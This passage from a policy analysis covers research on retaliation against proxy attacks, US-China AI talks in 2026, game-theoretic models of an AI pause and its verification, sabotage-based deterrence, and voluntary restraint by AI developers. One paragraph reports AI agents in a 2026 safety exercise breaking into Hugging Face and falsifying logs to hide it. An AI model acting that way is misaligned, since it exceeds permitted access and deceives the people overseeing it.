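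The two results are compatible because the cadets knew at once which group had attacked. Even cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor had a known target, and 72% chose to retaliate against the insurgents. Most of these cadets (58%) suspected that a state was behind the attack, but only 8% chose to retaliate against that state. Doubt about who carried out an attack therefore seems to reduce support for retaliation, while doubt about a sponsor's role mostly directs retaliation at the proxy. A state that wants no retaliation at all has more reason to delay discovery of the attacker than to hire a proxy that everyone can identify.

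### What governments did in real crises

Survey respondents risk nothing by favouring force. In *Escalation Management in Gray Zone Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Murauskaite and colleagues (2022) instead used a database of international crises to study what governments had done. They found that states were more likely to respond violently when challenged by a proxy than when challenged directly by a rival state.

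The figures come from a presentation that Wilkenfeld and colleagues gave in 2021 under the same title. It covers 369 crises between 1963 and 2015, and proxies set off 81 of them.

| How the crisis began | Number of crises | Violent response |
|---|---|---|
| Violence by a proxy | 71 | 79% |
| Violence by the rival state | 138 | 58% |
| Non-violent act by a proxy | 10 | 50% |
| Non-violent act by the rival state | 150 | 29% |

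After adjustment for other differences, the estimated effect of a proxy was 22 percentage points across all crises and 18 points in crises that began with violence. The evidence on non-violent proxies is limited because there were only ten cases.

Proxies began with violence in 88% of their crises, compared with 48% for rival states, so violence could explain much of the apparent effect of using a proxy. *Responding to Proxy Violence in International Crises* (2020), an earlier draft by the same team, reached that conclusion. In almost the same set of crises, the effect of a proxy fell from 29 points to 15 once the analysis controlled for violence at the start. Among crises that began violently, the difference between proxies and states was not statistically significant. The unadjusted gap in violent responses to violent attacks hardly changed between the two versions, from 19 points to 21.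 The later analysis made somewhat different adjustments, so the extra effect of a proxy seems to depend on fairly small choices about method.

Real governments were also much more willing than the cadets to attack the sponsor. When a proxy's violence started a crisis, the victim attacked the sponsoring state at some point in 48 of 71 cases (68%). When the rival state had used violence itself, the victim attacked it in 110 of 135 cases (81%). Using a proxy may therefore protect the sponsor, but far less than the cadets' answers suggest. Wilkenfeld and colleagues consider the evidence for this protection inconclusive because their statistical model fitted the data too poorly.

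Part of the gap comes from how cases were selected for the database. An event counts as a crisis only if a government sees a threat to its basic values, limited time to respond and a higher chance of fighting. A proxy attack that the government dismissed would usually not appear. Researchers also identified proxies partly from what the victim believed, so a crisis might not count as a proxy crisis if the sponsor's denial succeeded. The figures therefore describe cases in which deniability had largely failed, and they can't show what share of all proxy attacks lead to strikes on a sponsor.

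States also choose when to use proxies, and they may prefer them in bitter conflicts where a violent response was likely anyway. Wilkenfeld and colleagues adjusted for long-running conflicts, ethnic disputes and the seriousness of the threat, but such adjustments rarely capture everything that made a government expect a fight.

### Putting off the risk

The cadets made one decision, but peripheral conflict usually involves a series of incidents. If each incident independently carried a 7% chance of an armed strike on the sponsor, the chance of at least one strike over ten incidents would be about 52%. The cadets' 7% measured opinion, not the probability that a government would attack, but the calculation shows why restraint after one incident may not keep a long campaign contained.

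Wargames can follow decisions over several rounds. CSIS ran 20 crisis simulations in the autumn and winter of 2021, according to The Diplomat's *Shadow Risk*. CSIS's own account, also titled *Shadow Risk*, reports that every team playing the United States put off the risk when it faced a fictional Chinese grey-zone campaign. The teams preferred slower measures, such as selling more weapons to partners or repositioning American forces, to a direct response. They were then statistically more likely to escalate in later rounds.

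The players avoided danger at first and accepted more of it when the crisis dragged on. CSIS calls this pattern "shadow risk" and contrasts it with a common account of 1914, in which Germany went to war early because it feared its rivals would soon be stronger.

This is a plausible way for a peripheral conflict to spread, but we can't tell from the games whether delay caused the escalation. No American team hit back immediately, so there was none to compare with those that waited. A longer crisis also gives players more provocations to answer, and they might have escalated just as much after an early response. The sample is also small, with only twenty games, and players on the same team influence each other, so their choices can't be counted as separate observations.

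The stakes probably also affect how people respond. CSIS's *Eyes Everywhere* describes another game, in which none of the players was eager to risk war with a nuclear power over little-known Arctic islands, even though NATO's credibility was involved.

### From respondents to governments

The cadets know more about military options than most survey respondents. About 89% were in their last two years at West Point and would normally become army officers soon afterwards. Junior officers help choose targets and plan small operations, as Sukin and Hedgecock point out, but they do not decide whether to attack Iran. The cadets' views are therefore more useful for predicting the next exchange of fire with a militia than for predicting whether a president would strike its sponsor.

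Earlier research found cadets more hawkish than civilians, so the percentages who wanted force probably don't apply to governments. The difference in support for force after an attack by the Iranian army and one by its proxy may apply better, since equally hawkish cadets read about both, but it is uncertain for other rivals. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Sukin and Hedgecock chose it partly because a conventional attack on it was plausible. Perhaps few cadets would have wanted to strike Russia or China under any version, so using a proxy could have made little difference.

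Experts may be more cautious than the public. In *Extended Deterrence Dilemmas in the Grey Zone* (2019), Murauskaite, Quinn and colleagues combined a survey experiment on the American public with two online simulations for experts, all about a limited Russian incursion in the Baltic states. The public was reluctant to use military force to help an ally there. The experts were more reluctant than the public, and hesitated even to use NATO channels to resolve the crisis.

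A government can also try to keep an attack quiet, as in Carson's cases of fighting that both sides hid, but everyone who answers a survey about an attack has already heard about it. Surveys can therefore show how much pressure a leader would face after an attack became public, but they are of little use for studying attacks that leaders keep out of the news.

The studies give little reason to think that using proxies prevents retaliation, but some reason to think that it changes the target. The evidence is weaker on whether this keeps conflict peripheral, because the cadets almost always spared Iran, but governments in acknowledged crises usually attacked the sponsor.

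### How to test for shielding

None of these studies varied whether the two countries had an agreement that the respondent might want to save, so they can't show whether people tolerate a peripheral attack to preserve it. Murauskaite and colleagues come closest, because they interpret American reluctance in the Baltics partly as a hope that giving way would preserve global stability. That resembles shielding, with global stability in place of a treaty, but it is their interpretation of respondents' attitudes, which the experiment didn't test.

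A direct test would describe the same proxy attack with and without a treaty in force. The comparison is not quite as simple as it sounds, because respondents who read about a treaty may assume that the rival is friendlier or less dangerous. A softer response could then come from that assumption and not from any wish to save the treaty. A third version would help to separate the two:

| Version | What respondents read about long-range missiles |
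|---|---|
| No treaty | Each country has 700 missiles, and no agreement limits them |
| Secure treaty | A treaty limits each country to its present 700, and American analysts expect it to survive retaliation |
| Treaty at risk | The same treaty is in force, but the analysts expect retaliation against the sponsor to end it |

If the treaty shields the sponsor, fewer respondents should want to punish the sponsor when the treaty is at risk than when it is secure. A difference in responses between a secure treaty and no treaty would suggest that the treaty affects how respondents see the rival. The warning that the treaty is at risk should come from American analysts, because a threat from the rival might anger respondents and make them want to retaliate more.

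Respondents should say separately whether to respond, whom to target and how much force to use. This would avoid the main problem in the cadet study, because researchers could compare the answers directly without classifying them by the kind of attack. If shielding protects only the sponsor, respondents should still be willing to strike the proxy when the treaty is at risk.

The experiment could also vary denial while keeping the evidence constant. Bloch and McManus did this in *Denying the Obvious*, which used three surveys about an attack on American merchant ships and gave every respondent evidence that the accused country, Iran or Qatar, was responsible. In a test of shielding, half the respondents in each group would also read the sponsor's denial. If a denial gives people an excuse to overlook an attack, it should have the largest effect when they have a treaty to save.

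A reliable answer would need more people per version than the cadet study had. Suppose 60% would punish the sponsor when the treaty was secure and 50% when it was at risk. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or roughly 1,150 for the three versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing whether denial changes the effect of the treaty would take considerably more people. Serving officials would be the best respondents but are hard to recruit in such numbers, so a large public survey followed by a smaller one of officials is probably more realistic.

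The same scenario could be used to study the sponsor, with respondents playing advisers who decide whether to arm a rebel group against a rival. There would again be no treaty, a secure one or one at risk. If treaties have a permissive effect, support for arming the rebels should be higher under a secure treaty than under none, as long as respondents also think that nuclear war has become less likely. If treaties have a dampening effect, support should be lower when arming the rebels might end the treaty.

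## States under a future limit on AI development

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no binding agreement limiting frontier AI (the most capable systems at any given time), and no other pair of states appears to have one. Evidence on how rivals would behave under such a limit therefore comes from models, scenarios and analogies with nuclear arms. The US-Chinese rivalry is easier to study because the two countries already compete in most of the areas a limit might push them into.

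### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in the name of the talks. The U.S. calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both announcements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, which does not commit either country to limit anything.

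Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue would cover the testing of advanced models before release, human control and the incident channel, but he did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

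According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the military understanding would work. It was also unclear whether the incident channel was operating, or whether the dialogue had held its promised November round separately from the summit.

The planned US-China channel for AI incidents partly resembles the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, which named specific manoeuvres that crews on both sides could see. AI incidents are harder to define. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before they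 tell each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks, but outsiders may not be able to tell them apart. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government could pass off a deliberate intrusion as a similar accident, which would let it deny responsibility without relying on a rebel group or hired criminal.

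### Where the rivalry could go

If the two governments agreed to stop training more capable models, they could still compete through espionage, copying models through their outputs, chip smuggling, computing sites in third countries, sabotage, military uses of permitted AI, and pressure on Taiwan.

AI espionage cases already reach the courts. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. A thief would gain more from a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with the weights and enough chips could run the model.

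A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its Claude models. These figures come from a competitor and don't show how much the companies' models improved. Distillation would also complicate a limit on the computing used in training, since a developer can gain a lot from good answers with a fairly small training run.

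Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that advanced Nvidia chips were found in a data centre used by China Telecom.

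Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover this service because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company that could not import a chip could therefore use the same chip remotely in a country such as Malaysia.

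A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the data centre starts serving such customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk that buyers there will pass chips on.

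Chinese companies' renting of computing abroad is probably the best current example of displacement in AI. Export controls limited shipping chips but not renting them, and customers used the gap until the regulator tried to close it. But China never agreed to the limit, so the case doesn't show how a state would treat an agreement it valued. Chinese companies with foreign customers would also have rented some computing abroad even without export controls.

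Sabotage of AI training remains mostly hypothetical, though the infrastructure it depends on is vulnerable. In June 2025 a Taiwanese court sentenced the Chinese captain of a cargo ship to three years in prison for damaging an undersea cable. In March 2026 Amazon said drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war with Iran.

A limit on training would also leave armies free to use their existing models for planning, cyberattacks or controlling drones. Bessent said the understanding reached in Shenzhen had nothing to do with competition between the United States and China. He called the American lead the best defence against Chinese models that attackers were already using.

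Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so control of the island could help determine who could train large models once a limit ended. China held large military exercises around Taiwan in April and December 2025.

### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long two rivals could sustain a pause. Gan assumes that one country is six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer.

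In the simplest version, if the leader stops and the follower carries on, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

G is the gap in capability, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that had kept pace through its own research alone would need six months to catch up, the same as its lag. If diffusion had supplied about 80% of its progress, it would need 12 months, because diffusion would help less as the gap narrowed. Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as models improve, also starts from a catch-up time of 12 months and puts the initial diffusion share at 81%.

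Under an agreement, both countries pause AI development. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The leader's response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. This window shrinks during the pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries does not change, because both keep installing chips. In the model, their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster.

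In the example, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the rival does not answer in time. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it restarts development and the cheating country gets 1. A 32% chance of timely discovery is just enough to deter cheating, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from restraint. If the rival has less time to respond, monitoring must be more intensive to keep that chance at 32%.

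Each country pays for the monitoring, and will refuse if the cost exceeds the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race.

| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of the monitoring needed | Value of cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Cooperation is worth more than a race until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If the agreement also commits both countries to the same safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation is safer, which raises its value and makes it last until month 25.5. With monitoring at half the cost, it lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned three-year pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents an agreement from the start.

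These dates are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values the two countries place on survival and control. The example also assumes much milder risks than the scenario on which Gan based the rest of the model. Under that scenario's risks, a race at the start of the pause would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Cooperation would then work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

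Two other assumptions matter for actual negotiations. The monitoring cost includes resources but not the danger of revealing secrets to an enemy, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. A 32% chance of catching a cheater makes cheating unattractive on average, but about two in three attempts would still succeed, so a country that feared permanent defeat might want much better odds.

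In this model, the window shrinks because computing power grows, so an agreement that also froze the stock of chips would stop it from shrinking. If computing power grew faster, doubling every three months, cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9.

### When theft changes the core balance

Espionage against an AI company can give the thief the capability that an agreement limits, whereas victory in Angola did not give the Soviet Union more missiles. If diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, a theft campaign could change the balance in the area the agreement covers more than a modest breach of the training limit would.

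Under the simple version of Gan's formula, if spies doubled the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the follower would catch a stopped leader in about 8.2 months instead of 12. Stolen weights could close the gap almost at once, leaving the leader no response window under Gan's first definition. An agreement could then survive only if a cheater needed a substantial further lead to gain a decisive advantage.

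Better security should lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up. Gan estimates that halving diffusion would add 2.9 months, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5 months. Guarding a model could therefore be about as important to a pause as controlling chips, although Gan does not estimate what either measure would cost.

Gan derived the 81% from a forecast that a follower four to eight months behind would take roughly a year to catch up, not from a measurement of theft. Diffusion also includes published papers and other knowledge that spreads lawfully, and the model doesn't estimate how much of it is stolen. A follower under a pause could also steal secrets and store them without using them. The visible gap would then stay the same, but the follower would need less time for a breakout, and inspectors who monitored only data centres would miss the change.

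### Four outcomes in a race for superintelligence

The countries Gan describes already prefer mutual restraint to a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when countries would have that preference. Their model concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields.

Each of two states can race or pause. A state that pauses makes its system safe but moves more slowly, while one that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Losing control costs both states C. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when:

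C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−B))L − 1

L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing helps against a rival that pauses. If the rival races, the state should pause anyway when:

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^B − 1)L − 1

An example with W = 1 and B = 0.75 shows how the two conditions produce four outcomes. The last two columns give the values of C that lead to each outcome.

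| Outcome | What the states do | Evenly matched | Leader has an 80% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.76 | Below 0.27 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Does not occur | 0.27 to 1.81 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 2.16 | Above 1.81 |

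If losing control is twice as bad as winning is good (C = 2), both states pause when one is well ahead. If spies then help the other state catch up, the same value of C leads to Trust, where either state may race because it expects the other to. Theft can therefore make a pause less secure even if neither state has broken it.

Hostility elsewhere could do similar damage by making defeat look worse. For evenly matched states and a C of 0.5, mutual restraint is possible if W is 0.7 but not if it is 1. If a confrontation over Taiwan convinced each government that losing the race would leave it at the other's mercy, they could move from Trust to Preemption.

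Roussel and colleagues do not model peripheral conflict, so these effects are inferences from their formulas. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, the states choose only once, and a "pause" is closer to slow, safe development than to a halt, since one of the states still wins.

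The outcome depends on what leaders believe about C. Concern is rising, according to Roussel and colleagues, who cite opinion polls, expert statements and government action since 2023. Part of that evidence is now out of date, including Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Sabotage as a way to enforce a limit

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race for AI dominance. Each state would hold back because it would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt. The three call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers.

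States would use espionage to learn what their rivals were building. If a project looked threatening, a rival might first covertly sabotage a training run. It could then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply and, as a last resort, to physical strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to lead to a general war.

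Under this proposal, states enforce the core limit through peripheral conflict. More hacking would not necessarily mean that rivalry had moved into unregulated areas, since some of the hacking would be enforcement. To an outside observer, an intrusion meant to find out whether a rival was cheating could look just like one meant to steal its model, and the same spies might do both.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not notice a dangerous project in time, or may attack a harmless one by mistake. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm could produce a large advance without new buildings. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised many Western analysts with a strong model that apparently needed relatively little computing power.

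Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a serious attempt at superintelligence would be hard to hide from a capable intelligence service, because it would involve many employees and large computing sites, and companies' security is poor. Gan's example gives this some support, since a 32% chance of discovery could be enough to deter cheating. But Gan assumes that there are no false alarms and that the victim responds by restarting its own research. If the victim instead attacked a data centre, a false alarm could start a war rather than just waste time and money.

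The reply also depends on companies remaining easy to penetrate. Poor security makes enforcement easier, but it helps a follower steal the leader's work and shorten the time available to respond. Better security would protect the lead but make it harder to reassure a rival.

Iran's nuclear programme is a partial comparison. A cyberattack usually attributed to the United States and Israel destroyed many of its centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and expanded the programme. The 2015 deal then did more to limit enrichment. After the deal collapsed, open bombing replaced covert sabotage. China and the United States would both be harder to bomb than Iran. That might make them more cautious, but it also makes the final steps of the proposed deterrent less credible.

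### Plan A and the draft agreement

Two proposals for a formal limit would rely more on inspectors. In Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume it in 2040. According to Gan, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, companies may train models only at audited sites, and research becomes transparent.

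The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to work on superintelligence, published a stricter plan in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, and prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the limits harder to verify.

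Both plans would extend the limit to chip smuggling and foreign data centres. The draft agreement would apply to much smaller sites than the American remote-access rule, whose threshold is about 47 times as high. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips in Brazil could stay below the American threshold, but the draft agreement would require those chips to be monitored.

Plan A and the draft would affect theft differently. Plan A's transparent research would let a follower read openly much of what its spies now have to steal. That removes a reason for espionage but could also speed up a breakout. The draft would instead restrict the research itself, although inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can detect theoretical work.

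The draft also gives a role to states' own intelligence services and to whistleblowers, and it allows "protective actions", from economic pressure to disabling data centres, against a state that threatens to build a dangerous system. Like the proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, it relies partly on hostile acts to preserve the limit, but a coalition with agreed procedures should be less likely than a single frightened government to act on a false alarm. A large power could still call an attack enforcement when its real aim was to hold back a competitor.

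Neither set of training limits would settle a dispute over Taiwan or regulate what armies do with existing models. Adding those subjects to the negotiations would give each side more reasons to withhold agreement, and negotiators in the 2026 talks have not yet found a way to monitor even the understanding on military AI.

Critics doubt that governments would comply. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That objection is strongest against a one-sided pause, as in Gan's model, where the follower overtakes a leader that stops alone after 12 months. A mutual pause with inspections partly answers it, but Gan's example suggests that inspections could become too expensive well before the end of Plan A's five-year pause. The comparison is rough because the example covers three years and lets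 computing power keep growing.

It may be harder to design an agreement that lasts politically. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, so their short-term interests can conflict with the country's long-term interests. Plan A would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032, before the pause began, and 2036, during it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make its limits less effective.

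### What carries over from nuclear arms

The common-cause explanation applies most easily to a limit on AI, because Chinese hacking, American chip controls and the dispute over Taiwan all began before any such limit, as proxy wars began before SALT. Researchers could start recording thefts, smuggling cases and military incidents now to have a baseline. Detection would probably change too, though, since an agreement that brought in inspectors and whistleblowers would uncover more offences even if the number committed stayed the same.

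An arms agreement can make states more willing to risk conflict only if it removes a fear that was restraining them. Nuclear weapons and the losses they would expect in a war already restrain the United States and China over Taiwan, and would still do so under an AI limit. A limit might reduce the risk of war, because without one, a state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI would have a reason to attack chip factories or data centres before that happened.

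James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy at the University of Aberdeen, worries about leaders who feel too safe in a nuclear stalemate. In *Revisiting the 'Stability–Instability Paradox' in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2024), he disputes the assumption that such a stalemate will keep smaller conflicts small. He uses fictional scenarios to argue that AI-enabled weapons could speed up fighting and make escalation harder to control.

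Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) includes a scenario in which a "flash war" between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait kills millions of people within hours. Investigators later find that neither side had used fully autonomous weapons. The scenario is not evidence of how likely such a war is, but it suggests that the Shenzhen understanding might not be enough, since a human could approve the first operation and still lose control of what followed. If a training limit made leaders more confident while armies deployed more AI, those leaders might misjudge the risks they took in a crisis.

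Displacement could be stronger than it was with missiles, because chips are far more flexible than missile factories. In Gan's calibration, a company at full speed uses 50% of its computing power for research on more capable models, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. If a pause moved all the research chips to running existing models, the capacity to run them would more than double. Some of that capacity could go to cyber operations or military planning, and the owner could switch the chips back to forbidden training just as easily.

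Gan would add safety research to an agreement, which would make cooperation more valuable and also commit some of the spare chips to work that both sides want. Inspectors would have to check how each side used those chips after the training stopped.

Whether a government shields an AI agreement from other disputes will probably depend on the offence. It might overlook a military exercise to save the agreement, much as Brezhnev overlooked the bombing of North Vietnam before the 1972 summit. It would find it harder to overlook the theft of a model that was supposed to keep it ahead, because tolerating the theft would mean losing the lead that made a pause safe.

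The events of November 2026 show little sign of shielding so far. Washington published its remote-access rule three days before Trump met Xi, so it did not delay a new restriction to protect the talks. Bessent said the two leaders did not discuss spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive. They may have avoided the subject to protect the talks, but leaders have many other reasons to avoid such a subject, and the talks had not yet produced an agreement valuable enough to justify much shielding.

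An agreement would dampen conflict elsewhere only if both governments were afraid to lose it. The shared danger of losing control of AI could create that fear even between bitter rivals, as the danger of nuclear war did. But each government would also need to control the conduct that might end the agreement. Moscow could order its pilots to avoid certain areas over Korea, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted without any government's orders. If similar agents attacked a Chinese hospital during a pause, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. It could use the incident channel to do so, but this would help only if Beijing believed the message.

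## AI developers under voluntary restraints

AI companies can limit themselves without waiting for their governments. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their training, although no law required it and either could resume at any time. Both could still compete in other ways, as the superpowers could under their arms agreements.

But companies compete for customers, staff and capital, and they rarely use force. They are also subject to courts, which can support restraint by enforcing contracts between rivals, or hinder it by punishing rivals that agree to hold back their products, since such a deal may be an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that companies could start earning public confidence without waiting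 for an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. So far, AI companies have mostly restrained themselves individually.

Displacement between companies can also be harmless. If a company that has stopped training its next model repairs its security instead, almost everyone gains. We therefore need to know whether the shift in effort hurt anyone, as well as whether it happened.

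### Three earlier cases

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. One kind could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with most other animal DNA. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules graded by risk.

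Berg, who had organised the moratorium, later recalled that scientists had observed it universally. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no clear breach has come to light since. The moratorium was easier to keep because it was short, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and a scientist who broke it could not have published the results without admitting the breach.

Displacement is easier to see under the stricter federal rules that followed in 1976, when several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. The rules required the highest level of containment for work with natural human genes, so a Harvard group took its experiment to a British military laboratory at Porton Down. The new company Genentech won the race in 1978 with genes that its partners had assembled chemically, which the rules treated much more leniently. The rules may not have prompted that choice, because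 Sally Smith Hughes recounts in *Genentech* (2011) that the chemists had applied for a grant to build a gene this way before the rules came out. If the rules did shift some of the work, the result was a safer method and a useful drug.

The second case began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or easier to catch through the air. It asked scientists with other funding to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency later let ten of them continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for such research.

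During the pause, the NIH funded experiments on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through the American organisation EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016 the NIH decided that the experiments fell outside the pause, as long as the researchers stopped and reported any modified virus that grew much better than its parent. In 2023 the US health department's inspector general found that neither the NIH nor EcoHealth had monitored the work effectively. The case shows how hard it was to decide which experiments the pause covered. Some critics say that the pause drove dangerous research to China, but it did not cause the move abroad. The grant had started in June 2014, four months before the pause, and laboratories in China and the Netherlands were also doing related work before 2014. The pause may still have caused a smaller shift, because nobody seems to have counted such experiments by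 country before and after it.

The chemical industry offers a better test because many firms stayed outside its voluntary programme, Responsible Care. The main American trade association required its members to join from 1989, five years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with other firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and judged the plant against others of similar size in the same line of business.

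Members tended to pollute more than their peers when they joined, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no penalties or outside checks at the time, and King and Lenox concluded that some firms had joined for the reputation without doing the work. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

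These firms were failing in the core domain, since they had promised to control emissions. The study therefore offers little evidence about displacement, but it does point to another risk for AI. A company can improve its image with a voluntary promise while doing less than competitors that promised nothing. King and Lenox could detect this only because federal law required plants inside and outside the programme to publish their toxic emissions.

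### What the developers limited in 2026

In the first relevant change of 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The new version, 3.0, took effect on 24 February. According to Mentat, an unsigned summary of reporting in Time, Anthropic would now pause only if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk was material. It kept its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and its board oversight.

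The new condition makes sense for a company that fears being overtaken by a less careful one. But if every developer adopted it and each believed it was slightly behind, none would have to stop. In practice, Anthropic restrained itself more after weakening the promise than before, so its formal policy did not predict its conduct well.

The main restraints since then, with some of what happened around them, were these:

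| When | What the developer limited | What continued | What rivals did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training aimed at new releases for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | Preparations for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September | Meta and xAI released new models |
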